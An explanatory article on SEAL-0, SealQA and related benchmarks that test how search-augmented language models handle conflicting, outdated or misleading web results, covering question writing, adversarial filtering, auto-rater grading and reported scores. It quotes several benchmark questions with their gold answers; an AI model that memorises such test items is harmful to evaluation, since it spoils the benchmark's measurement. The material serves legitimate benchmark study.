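# Benchmarks for research agents facing conflicting or unreliable web evidence: SEAL-0 and related tests

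## Search-augmented models and the faults in what they find

A search-augmented model is a language model that answers questions using documents it retrieves, usually web search results. Without them, it has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned before its training ended. Searching provides newer and more detailed information, but it also returns pages that are outdated, wrong or in conflict with each other, and the model has to work out which to rely on.

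Researchers test how well models handle faulty search results with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The best known is SEAL-0, the 111-question core of *SEALQA* (2025), by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues. In newer tests, researchers plant false documents in a closed collection and measure how the model's answers change.

### From question to answer

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of search results that disagree, uses the example question "How many people have been on the International Space Station?" The model first has to decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude models search when a request depends on current or changing information and answer directly when it rests on stable facts. The number of visitors changes, so the model writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked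 list. Each entry has a title, a web address and usually a snippet, which is a few lines of text from the page. Some tools add a date. For this question, the results included pages that gave 244 people as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024.

The model can now answer from the snippets or gather more evidence. OpenAI's *Web search*, another developer guide, lists the available actions: run a search, open a page, search for text inside a page. A careful model might open the March 2024 page to check exactly what it counts, then search again for a later figure. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At every step the model has a history *h* = (*q*, *o*, *a*), where *q* is the question, *o* is everything the tools have returned so far and *a* is the list of actions taken. It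 uses that history to choose whether to search, fetch a page or stop. Once it stops, it writes an answer from the evidence it has gathered.

The model must judge for itself when it has read enough. Anthropic says a model typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison, and developers can cap the number. OpenAI also limits how much text the search tool returns in one run, unless the developer lifts the limit. These limits are part of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompt, search tool, limits and output format. The same model may therefore see different pages and give different answers in two different harnesses.

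An agent can fail at any step even when the web holds the right answer. Yu and colleagues describe agents that stop before they have enough evidence, and agents that retrieve the right passage and then ignore it. Others rely on search snippets and never open the page. This is a particular problem when results disagree, because the conflict may exist only in the snippets. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in Toyota's history, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car.

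### Pasted results, search tools and research agents

Some search-augmented models never run this loop. In the simplest arrangement, an ordinary program searches and pastes the results into the prompt. For example, FreshPrompt, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs*, sends the user's question word for word to Google as a single query and collects the snippets with their source, date and title. It sorts them from oldest to newest, so that the most recent are closest to the question, and puts the last ten (for GPT-4) into the prompt after five worked examples. The model then answers once. It cannot rephrase the query or ask for another page, even if the question's wording attracts bad results. Vu and colleagues name the single query as a limitation of the method.

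With tool use, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again with different words, as in the space station example. A deep-research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps before it answers or writes a report. OpenAI describes deep research runs that last several minutes and often draw on hundreds of sources. Products differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientific work, finds them converging on one pattern of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

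An agent that opens a hundred pages has more chances to encounter an error than a model given ten pasted snippets, but also more chances to catch one. According to Yu and colleagues, the main difficulty for agents that write reports is reconciling sources, whereas in simpler fact-finding it is locating the fact. They describe a failure in which the agent relies on the first or most prominent source it finds and includes an unchecked claim in the final text.

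### Kinds of fault

Many bad search results simply don't answer the question. When asked where peaches come from, Google returned pages that correctly named China, but also one whose author had found "the best peaches I have ever put in my mouth" at a farm in Placerville, California. The Placerville page is a distractor, meaning that it looks relevant but does not support the correct answer. Papers also call such a page a "hard negative".

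Shared names produce distractors too. A search for the population of Springfield returns figures for several American towns. If the question was about Springfield, Illinois, the other figures are distractors. If the question did not specify which Springfield, several answers are correct, and the fault is in the question. "CI" has the same problem in a police context, where it can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector.

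Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five categories and pair each category with the response they think a person would normally give. They leave out pages that don't answer the question, which they do not count as a source of conflict.

| Category | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | A clear, direct answer with no show of doubt |
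| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Sources argue both ways | Report the disagreement and summarize the sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? 35, 37 or 38 | Give the most recent figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
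| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? 4 April or 30 May 2017 | Disregard the wrong source and answer from reliable ones |

The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart. Annotators had to judge whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. If so, the answers are complementary.

A response that suits one category can be wrong for another. Setting out both sides is right for the diabetes question but wrong for *Prison Break*, where Cattan and colleagues fail a response that gives the correct premiere date and then adds that the season "was released on May 30, 2017". They also fail a response that presents the space station counts as rival claims, because the lower figure is just older. Models often make this sort of mistake, even when their facts are correct.

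These faults are hard to tell apart partly because a page doesn't show which kind it has. An outdated count and a miscount both appear as a number that differs from the others, and a date helps identify only the outdated one. In the *Prison Break* case, another search result gives 30 May 2017 as the day the season ended, so the "misinformation" probably came from someone copying the wrong date, with no intent to deceive.

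Only 5 of the 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues assembled fell under misinformation, which they attribute to search engines keeping unreliable pages out of the top ten results. Most researchers who study false information have therefore had to create it by altering genuine text. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reused the definitions of the five categories word for word in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* to test whether small classifiers that are cheap to run could recognize them.

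The scheme has no category for searches that find no answer, so Cattan and colleagues dropped 18 such queries. Pham and colleagues kept questions like these and labelled the search results "unhelpful", reserving "conflicting" for results that mix correct and misleading answers.

### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Documents can conflict with the model's parametric knowledge as well as with each other. A model whose training ended in 2022 may have learned that 258 people have visited the space station, and then read a page that gives 279. It should believe the page. But if it remembers the correct premiere date of *Prison Break* and reads the page with the wrong one, it should trust its memory. A rule that always favours the page or always favours memory would get one of these cases wrong.

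*ConflictScore* (2026), a work on measuring how models handle disagreement, notes that most early research dealt with this second type of conflict. One common method, which Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) describe in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, is to replace the correct name in a passage with another of the same type and see which one the model reports. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models stick to what they remember when the documents include evidence on both sides, but readily accept a coherent, convincing document that contradicts their memory.

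In real searches, the two types of conflict occur together. When pages disagree, a model can answer from the ones that match its memory, and this works as long as the memory is correct and up to date. A correct answer to a question with conflicting results is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the sources, because the answer may already have been in its memory.

### How often results conflict

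The most useful estimate comes from Liu and colleagues, who took 1,510 factual questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Paid annotators looked at each result separately and noted the answer it supported. A question counted as conflicting if any two results supported different answers. For example, the results for "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?" suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

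About 25% of the questions had conflicting results. Ten percent had at least three different answers and 3% had at least four. Questions with conflicting results had 2.47 answers on average. Almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who".

The figure is rough. Only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators also worked from snippets, which pushes the figure up because a disagreement that disappears on the full page, as in the Toyota example, would still count. But the researchers left out matters of opinion and questions with several right answers, both of which are common in web searches.

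Conflicts are more common in collections built to study disagreement, so their rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary searches find conflicts. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports explicit contradictions for 57.2% of 1,814 questions. Cattan and colleagues report a share of 65% and warn that it reflects how they chose their queries.

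*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compares the AI-written summary with the highlighted web page extract for 322 queries about baby care and pregnancy where Google showed both. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases. Only 1.8% of the pairs had yes-or-no contradictions, while 18.7% had mismatched numbers. A model that checks only for direct contradictions would therefore miss most of these inconsistencies.

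Going with the majority is of limited use when search results disagree. It was the most frequent reason Liu and colleagues' annotators gave for picking an answer, but only 29% of the conflicting questions had an answer supported by at least half the results.

Agreement between pages is also not always strong evidence, because the pages may repeat the same source. If five websites copy one press release, a model that counts pages will treat one source as five. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had already passed an automatic check of the answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to the same original source.

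### From FreshQA to harder questions

The first influential tests of search-augmented models mainly measured whether a model's answers were up to date, not how it handled conflicting or unreliable evidence. FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues released in 2023 along with FreshPrompt, has 600 questions in four groups. Three are defined by how often the answer changes: never (the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping), over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers), or within a year (Brad Pitt's most recent film). Questions in the fourth group rest on false premises. One asks which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

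Search raised GPT-4's score on FreshQA from 28.6% from memory to 75.6% with FreshPrompt, under strict grading that gives no credit to a response containing any false statement. But many FreshQA questions could be answered from the top of the results page. Copying Google's answer box, or the top result's snippet when there was no box, scored 39.6% overall and 68.3% on questions whose answers never change, without using a language model.

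In *SEALQA*, Pham and colleagues object that FreshQA and RealTime QA, a similar test that uses weekly news, consist largely of short factual queries that the top-ranked results answer directly. Real searches often return pages that are outdated, misleading or only superficially relevant. One of the critics, Tu Vu, is also the first author of *FreshLLMs*, which introduced FreshQA.

Other groups had meanwhile built question sets that each focused on one fault. WikiContradict uses passages that Wikipedia editors had tagged as contradictory, AmbigDocs covers different entities that share a name, and DebateQA collects debatable questions. SEAL-0 mixes the faults. It consists of natural-sounding questions that draw bad search results, and includes only those that several models got wrong every time over repeated attempts.

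## How SEAL-0 questions are written, filtered and graded

SEAL-0 is part of a larger collection, SealQA, which took six researchers eight months to build. Pham and colleagues spent more than an hour on the average question, including about 45 minutes on the first draft, and discarded many ideas that were too easy for the best models of the time. The work was released as a preprint in June 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

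### Writing and checking a question

The question writers were the paper's authors and some of their colleagues, all language-technology researchers. They looked at a few sample questions, then wrote new ones under two main constraints. A question had to sound natural but bring up ambiguous, conflicting or misleading results on a search engine such as Google. It also had to have exactly one correct answer, so writers would use "on what date" where most people would ask "when".

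Each writer also supplied the gold answer (the answer the benchmark counts as correct), at least one web page that supports it, and an explanation of any subtle reasoning. If the answer was likely to change, the writer had to choose a supporting page that someone keeps up to date. The writer then tried the question on several models and reworded it until they failed repeatedly.

Two or more graduate-level reviewers checked each question before an expert approved it. The team rechecked the web pages, answers and wording several times, and removed questions whose answers changed too often to keep up with.

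The researchers also labelled each question's search results by hand as conflicting or unhelpful. The accuracies Pham and colleagues report for each label correspond to 144 conflicting and 110 unhelpful questions. For the unhelpful ones, about 43% of the total, a model cannot find the answer in those results and has to try other queries, follow links or rely on memory. The labels can go out of date because search rankings change.

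The answers to 25.2% of the questions typically change within a year. Another 43.7% change over several years, and 31.1% never change. To keep the gold answers current, the team recorded the year each answer last changed and a date for its next check.

The benchmark's maintainers do seem to have updated it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 64 fast-changing questions. The reference year for 21 of these questions was 2026, after the benchmark's release. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 are therefore based on partly different answers. Hu and colleagues also told each model which year to answer for, because the meaning of words like "current" otherwise depends on the test date.

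The team also edits the questions. Between the preprint and the conference version, it changed a question about tuition fees for summer 2025 from the present tense to the past.

### Three sets and five types of question

SEAL-HARD contains the 111 SEAL-0 questions and another 143 that were difficult but did not pass the filter, for a total of 254. LongSeal uses the same 254 questions but gives the model a fixed set of documents instead of a search engine.

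The sets are small mainly because the questions take a lot of work to write. Pham and colleagues add that a small test is cheaper to run and easier to update. The drawback is that each question visibly affects the score. One more correct answer on SEAL-0 raises it by 0.9 percentage points.

The researchers sorted the questions into five types:

| Type | Share of questions | What the model has to do | Example |
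|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reasoning | 72.4% | Combine several facts, read a table or chart, count or calculate | Which baseball player has had the most cards sell for over a million dollars? (Babe Ruth) |
| Entity or event disambiguation | 58.3% | Tell similar things apart | What is the valency of mercury in mercury(I) chloride? (2) |
| Temporal tracking | 13.7% | Tell apart versions of the same thing at different times | Which award did three AI researchers most recently win together? |
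| Cross-lingual reasoning | 5.5% | Answer an English question from a source in another language | How many American films are in the French box office's top 100? (59) |
| False premise | 4.3% | Notice that the question assumes something untrue | Which cube number is the sum of two cubes in two ways? (None) |

The shares add up to about 154% because many questions belong to more than one type. Most involve counting, calculation or combining facts. Only 14 of the 254 questions are cross-lingual and only 11 have a false premise, so a model's score on either type depends on very few answers.

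### How the questions mislead

The award question is about the deep learning researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The gold answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, but the tempting answer is the 2018 Turing Award. The Turing Award is the best-known prize in computing, so most pages that mention the three researchers together are about it, and search results favour it.

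Those pages can all be accurate, since the three did win the Turing Award. The mistake is to assume that the most prominent award is also the latest. A model that picked the answer supported by the most pages would be wrong. It has to search specifically for later awards, even though the first results seem to answer the question.

The cube question works differently. The model has to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. This is almost word for word the description of 1729, a famous number in mathematics:

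1729 = 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³

Most search results are about 1729 because the wording is so similar. But the question specifies a cube, and 1729 is not one (12³ is 1728). The correct response is that no such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out two positive cubes adding up to another cube. The search results are accurate and agree with each other, but they are about a slightly different question.

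In the third example, the model must work out how many offices Google has opened in the Asia-Pacific region, Africa and the Middle East since the start of 2022. Pham and colleagues get the answer by comparing two versions of Wikipedia's list of offices. The version from 1 January 2022 lists 18 + 5 = 23 offices in these regions, and the version they treat as current lists 26 + 8 = 34. The gold answer is therefore 34 − 23 = 11.

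SealQA doesn't name a tempting wrong answer for the question about Google's offices. The question is probably hard because a search mostly brings up pages about the present. A model can easily find the 34 current offices, but it also needs to think to look for an old version of the list.

The gold answer may also be wrong, because subtracting one total from the other gives the net change, which equals the number of openings only if Google closed no offices in the meantime. If it closed one and opened 12, the method would give 11, and a model that correctly answered 12 would get no credit.

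Several of the published examples have little to do with disagreement between sources. The mercury question depends on a common confusion between valency, which is 2 in this compound, and oxidation state, which is +1. The tuition question is mostly arithmetic once a model has found the two rates. A father has one son taking 6 credit hours at $548.00 each and another taking 8 at $1,432.25, for a total of $14,746.

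A model can get a question wrong without searching, so not every error comes from misleading search results. When asked which two countries share the longest continuous border, GPT-5 treated the answer as a stable fact that didn't require a search, and answered Canada and the United States. The gold answer is Kazakhstan and Russia, because Alaska's border with Canada is separate from the rest of the US–Canada border.

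A wrong answer on SealQA can therefore come from relying on the wrong page, from incorrect information already in the model, or from miscounting. The overall score combines all three kinds of error.

### What the zero means

To select SEAL-0's questions, Pham and colleagues tested each candidate with and without web search on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the "mini" version of each, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Llama's web search used FreshPrompt, the method that pastes Google snippets into the prompt. A question qualified only if all the models failed across 10 to 15 attempts. Choosing test questions because particular models get them wrong is called adversarial filtering.

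The "0" in the name refers to these models' 0% accuracy, which the filter guarantees. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they handle bad search results and are a poor baseline for progress. If a newer model scores 40% on SEAL-0 and GPT-4.1 scores 0%, the gap exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers removed every question that GPT-4.1 answered correctly during filtering.

Results on SEAL-HARD show how much the selection of questions affects scores. GPT-4.1 with search answered 52 of the 254 questions correctly (20.5%). It scored zero on the 111 SEAL-0 questions, so all 52 correct answers came from the other 143, where its accuracy was about 36%.

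A question can also pass the filter by luck. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time will fail ten straight attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | Passes 10 attempts | Passes 15 attempts | Passes 100 attempts |
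|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 86% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 21% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 11% | 4% | Almost never |

The table includes a column for 100 attempts because Pham and colleagues don't specify whether the 10 to 15 attempts were per model or in total. Five models, each with and without search, make ten combinations. If each combination had ten attempts, all 100 had to fail for a question to be kept, which is a very strict test. If there were only ten attempts in total, each combination may have had one.

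The attempts may not be independent either. Someone who runs the same search ten times in one afternoon will probably get similar results each time, so one bad set can cause ten failures. The question might be much easier a month later, when the search results have changed.

All five models score 0.0% on SEAL-0 in the published results, with and without search. If those scores come from new runs and not from the filtering, they suggest that few questions passed the filter only because the models happened to miss them. A model with a 10% chance on every question would get about 11 of the 111 right on average.

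Models that were not used in the filter may still answer some SEAL-0 questions. None of the five filter models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model outside the filter, answered 5.4% of SEAL-0 correctly from memory in the first round of tests. The abstract of the conference version accordingly limits its claim of near-zero accuracy to leading "non-reasoning models".

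Filtering questions against one model may not make them hard for a stronger one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice law questions filtered to remove those a model could answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chose correctly only 20.4% of the time with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right, also without seeing the question. Web search is a different task, so we can't infer much about SEAL-0 from the size of the gap. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a question is hard for every model because it was hard for five.

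Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that stronger filter models lowered the scores of all the models tested, and that filtering could change their ranking. The effect could be especially large when the filter model and the tested model were built on the same pretrained model. Four of the five SEAL-0 filter models came from OpenAI, so the test may be somewhat harder for other OpenAI models that share their weaknesses, though nobody seems to have measured this.

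SEAL-0's filter is unusually strict. Pham and colleagues cite as a precedent SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Wei and colleagues also selected their questions for difficulty, but they required only one wrong answer out of four, mostly from versions of GPT-4, so GPT-4o could still score 38.2%. To check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models, they also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which they had not used in the selection. The best of these scored 28.9%.

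Strict filtering also makes questions with wrong gold answers more likely to get into SEAL-0, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The filter can't catch these mistakes, so human reviewers have to.

### Grading the answers

SealQA grades responses with an auto-rater, a language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the response, then marks the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The auto-rater is GPT-4o mini, one of the models that score zero on SEAL-0. Grading is easier than answering the questions because the auto-rater only has to compare the response with the gold answer.

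The grading instructions are adapted from SimpleQA and illustrate the three grades with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A response is correct if it contains the whole gold answer (Malia and Sasha) and doesn't contradict it. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer, for example by adding a third child called Susan. A response counts as not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the gold answer but doesn't contradict it, such as "I don't know".

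A model can express doubt and still get full credit, as in "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure." A response that lists several possibilities is graded incorrect even if one of them is right, so offering Malia and Sasha, or perhaps Malia and Jackie, fails.

The grade for an incomplete answer depends on its wording. If a question asks for the names of two children, a response of only "Malia" is graded "incorrect", but one that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child is graded "not attempted".

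On the award question, a model that found both prizes and couldn't decide which was the latest would get no credit for mentioning the right one. This is reasonable for questions with a single answer, but it means SealQA does not reward a model for reporting a disagreement it can't resolve.

Pham and colleagues added a rule that responses which contradict themselves are incorrect. For example, if the gold answer is 8 basketball players, a response that gives 8 but lists only 7 names is incorrect. The rule matters because many of the questions involve counting, and a model can reach the right total despite counting incorrectly. They also dropped SimpleQA's rule on rounded numbers, which accepted both 115k and 124k for a gold answer of 120k.

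Grading is otherwise fairly lenient. It focuses on whether the main answer is correct and consistent throughout the response, unlike FreshQA's strict grading, where any false statement loses credit. The auto-rater doesn't receive the search results or check the model's sources, so a lucky guess earns the same credit as an answer reached by comparing the evidence.

The main score is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Hu and colleagues note in their version of the grading instructions that only the "correct" grade earns credit. A model therefore gets the same score for declining to answer a question as for confidently giving a false answer.

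SimpleQA has the same three grades but uses them to distinguish between these two cases. Wei and colleagues also report the share of attempted questions that a model got right, and combine it with overall accuracy in an F-score:

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Suppose one model answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly and 70 incorrectly, while another gets 30 right, 20 wrong and declines 50. Both have an accuracy of 30%. But the second model is right on 60% of the questions it attempts, and its F-score is 40%, compared with 30% for the first.

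The F-score still encourages guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest giving one point for a correct answer, zero for no attempt and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

To check the auto-rater, two of SealQA's authors independently graded 100 answers and settled disagreements by discussion. Their final grades matched the auto-rater's 98% of the time. Because the sample was only 100 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to over 99%.

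High agreement is also easier to reach when most answers are wrong, as they were for most models in the first SealQA tests. If 90 of the 100 answers were wrong, a rater that marked everything incorrect would still agree with the humans 90% of the time. Wei and colleagues checked their original grader, also a language model, on a more balanced sample of 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not-attempted responses, and disagreed with only two of the grades. In both checks, the humans judged whether the grader had applied the gold answer properly, so the results don't show whether the gold answers are right.

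## What models have scored on SEAL-0 and SEAL-HARD

In mid-2025, the best model in the first SEAL-0 tests scored 17.1%. In October 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.3%. Different teams produced these figures with different search tools, so the overall rise is much clearer than the ranking of any two models.

### From 17% to 61%

The 17.1% came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that runs its own searches. At its best setting, it answered 19 of the 111 questions correctly, while the smaller o4-mini answered seven. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download) got more than six right in the first tests. In a longer list from Pham and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 scored 20.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8% and o3-pro 18.9%.

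GPT-5 scored 43.2% on SEAL-0, answering 48 questions correctly, and 63.8% on SEAL-HARD. The SEAL-HARD score is for high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model use more computation to think before it answers.

On the 143 SEAL-HARD questions outside SEAL-0, o3 at medium effort got 69 (48%) right. GPT-5 got 114 (80%) right, assuming its SEAL-0 and SEAL-HARD scores come from the same setting. On the same assumption, about two-thirds of the SEAL-HARD questions GPT-5 missed were SEAL-0 questions.

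Many of the 2026 scores come from teams that built their own search agents and reported other models' scores for comparison. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that coordinates several searches, and *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents small models trained to search. Both teams ran some of the competing models themselves and copied other scores from earlier reports.

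LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard covers six models and lists only scores that their developers reported. Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0* collects results from February 2026.

| Model or agent | SEAL-0 accuracy | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% | Run by Pang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.4% | Developer's figure, on LLM Stats |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.3% | Developer's figure, on LLM Stats |
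| Argus, eight parallel searches | 56.2% | Own system of Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4% | Listed by Wizwand |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 53.0% | Developer's figure, quoted by Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.5% | Earlier report, quoted by Pang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | Run by Zhang and colleagues |
| Glasseeker-9B | 50.0% | Own model of Pang and colleagues |
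| GLM-5.2 | 49.5% | Run by Pang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.6% | Run by Pang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.9% | Developer's figure, quoted by Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | Run by Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | Earlier report, quoted by Pang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.0% | Run by Zhang and colleagues |

Ranking models by the scores in the table gives some odd results. Kimi K2.6 scores 15 points below its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores nine points below Gemini 3 Pro. These gaps probably come from differences in how the models were tested, not from the newer models being worse. Zhang and colleagues gave the models they ran only two actions, searching and visiting a page, and no way to manage a long history, whereas developers usually test their models with a fuller set of tools. Scores for the same model can also differ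 considerably. Wizwand lists GPT-5 at high effort with 51.4%, while Pham and colleagues report 43.2%, a difference of nine questions.

Several of the figures, including 57.4% and 42.5%, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 111. They are probably averages over several runs or scores on only part of the set.

Scores are safer to compare when one team ran the models in the same way. Each model that Pang and colleagues ran received the top ten Google results for each query and a tool for reading pages, and the team blocked sites known to host benchmark answers. Under these conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 13 more questions correctly than GLM-5.2, which answered one more than Qwen3.6-27B.

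The newest figures cover these three models. The proprietary models in the same comparison are older. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, almost a year before *Glasseek* appeared, so the 61.3% is a poor guide to what the strongest proprietary models of late 2026 would score.

Pang and colleagues also used training to improve a model's score without making the model larger. Qwen3.5-9B initially scored 28.8% in their tests. Each training question contained several vague clues that together identify one target, plus decoy clues that also fit many other targets. Training on examples of successful searches raised the score to 34.2%, and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for right answers, raised it to 41.4%.

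The rest of the gain came from handling long searches better. When a search fills the model's context window, the software replaces the history with a summary. Summarizing alone raised the score only to 42.3%. Pang and colleagues then corrected a flaw in how training weighted searches that summaries had split into pieces, and the model reached 50.0%. That is higher than the 42.3% listed for GPT-5.2, which was tested in a different setup.

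### When search helped and when it hurt

Most models answered few SEAL-HARD questions from memory, and search helped some of them far more than others. The table shows accuracy on all 254 questions. "Built-in" means ChatGPT's own search rather than FreshPrompt, which pastes search snippets into the prompt. The GPT-5 mini scores are calculated from Pham and colleagues' separate results for questions with conflicting search results and questions with unhelpful ones.

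| Model | Search method | From memory | With search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Built-in | 16.9% | 60.2% | +43.3 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% | +26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% | +5.5 |
| GPT-4o | Built-in | 11.8% | 15.0% | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Built-in | 13.8% | 11.8% | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | FreshPrompt | 4.3% | 11.4% | +7.1 |
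| GPT-4.1 | FreshPrompt | 15.0% | 14.6% | −0.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | FreshPrompt | 14.6% | 12.2% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | FreshPrompt | 19.3% | 15.4% | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreshPrompt | 22.4% | 11.0% | −11.4 |

GPT-5 mini gained the most from search. It answered 53 fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 from memory but only nine fewer with search, which suggests that a model that searches well can make up for most of the gaps in its knowledge.

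DeepSeek-R1's correct answers fell from 57 to 28. Nearly all the losses were on questions it should have been able to answer from memory. It dropped from 26 correct to 12 on questions whose answers never change, and from 27 to 11 on those whose answers change slowly. It gained one correct answer on fast-changing questions, where it most needed new information. Some of the lost answers may have become refusals rather than errors, because Pham and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4.1 or o3 did.

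GPT-5 chose its own queries and could search again, while DeepSeek-R1 had to work with one set of snippets, so these results don't show that DeepSeek-R1 is far worse at judging sources. GPT-4.1 allows a better comparison of the search methods because Pham and colleagues ran it with both. It answered 52 questions correctly with built-in search, 37 with FreshPrompt, and 38 from memory.

FreshPrompt is at a particular disadvantage on this benchmark because it searches for each question verbatim, and the question writers chose their wording to bring up bad results. A model that rewrites the query can avoid some of those results.

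Self-Ask, the third method in the comparison, works partly in this way. It breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for each. To find the latest award that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won together, it might look up each researcher's recent awards, so the Turing Award would dominate the results less. Pham and colleagues found Self-Ask generally more effective than FreshPrompt, but both methods lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

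The models scored between 4.3% and 22.4% from memory, but with FreshPrompt's pasted snippets their scores were all between 11.0% and 15.4%. This is roughly what one would expect if the models mostly answered from the snippets and set aside what they knew. Qwen3-235B had few correct answers to lose, so its score rose, while DeepSeek-R1 had many and its score fell. Small models such as Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 3.5%, did worse with the same method, so ability still mattered.

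Built-in search doesn't always raise scores either. With it, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered six more questions whose answers change quickly, but six fewer whose answers never change and five fewer whose answers change slowly. The larger GPT-4.1 also got three fewer of the never-changing questions right, but its gains on the other questions more than offset that loss.

One reported gain on SEAL-HARD is probably too large. Pham and colleagues state that FreshPrompt raised a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.9% to 10.6%. But 0.9% is the model's score on SEAL-0, and no whole number of correct answers to SEAL-HARD's 254 questions gives that percentage. Their results by question type imply 19 correct answers from memory, or 7.5%, which would make the gain about three points instead of ten. They also report 0.0% for Llama-3.1-70B from memory, although their results by question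 type imply 11 correct answers. This discrepancy matters because they use the zero as evidence that larger models don't reliably do better.

### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Pham and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on SEAL-0 at three levels of reasoning effort. They found no pattern of higher scores with more effort, although reasoning models do score higher on many other tests when they think longer. The number of correct answers is in brackets.

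| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.7% (13) | 17.1% (19) | 14.4% (16) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7) | 5.4% (6) | 4.5% (5) |
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2) | 2.7% (3) | 1.8% (2) |

"SealQA" reports similar trends for GPT-5. It conjectures that longer reasoning gives misleading search results more influence: the model keeps returning to irrelevant or false material, builds on it, and ends up further from the answer.

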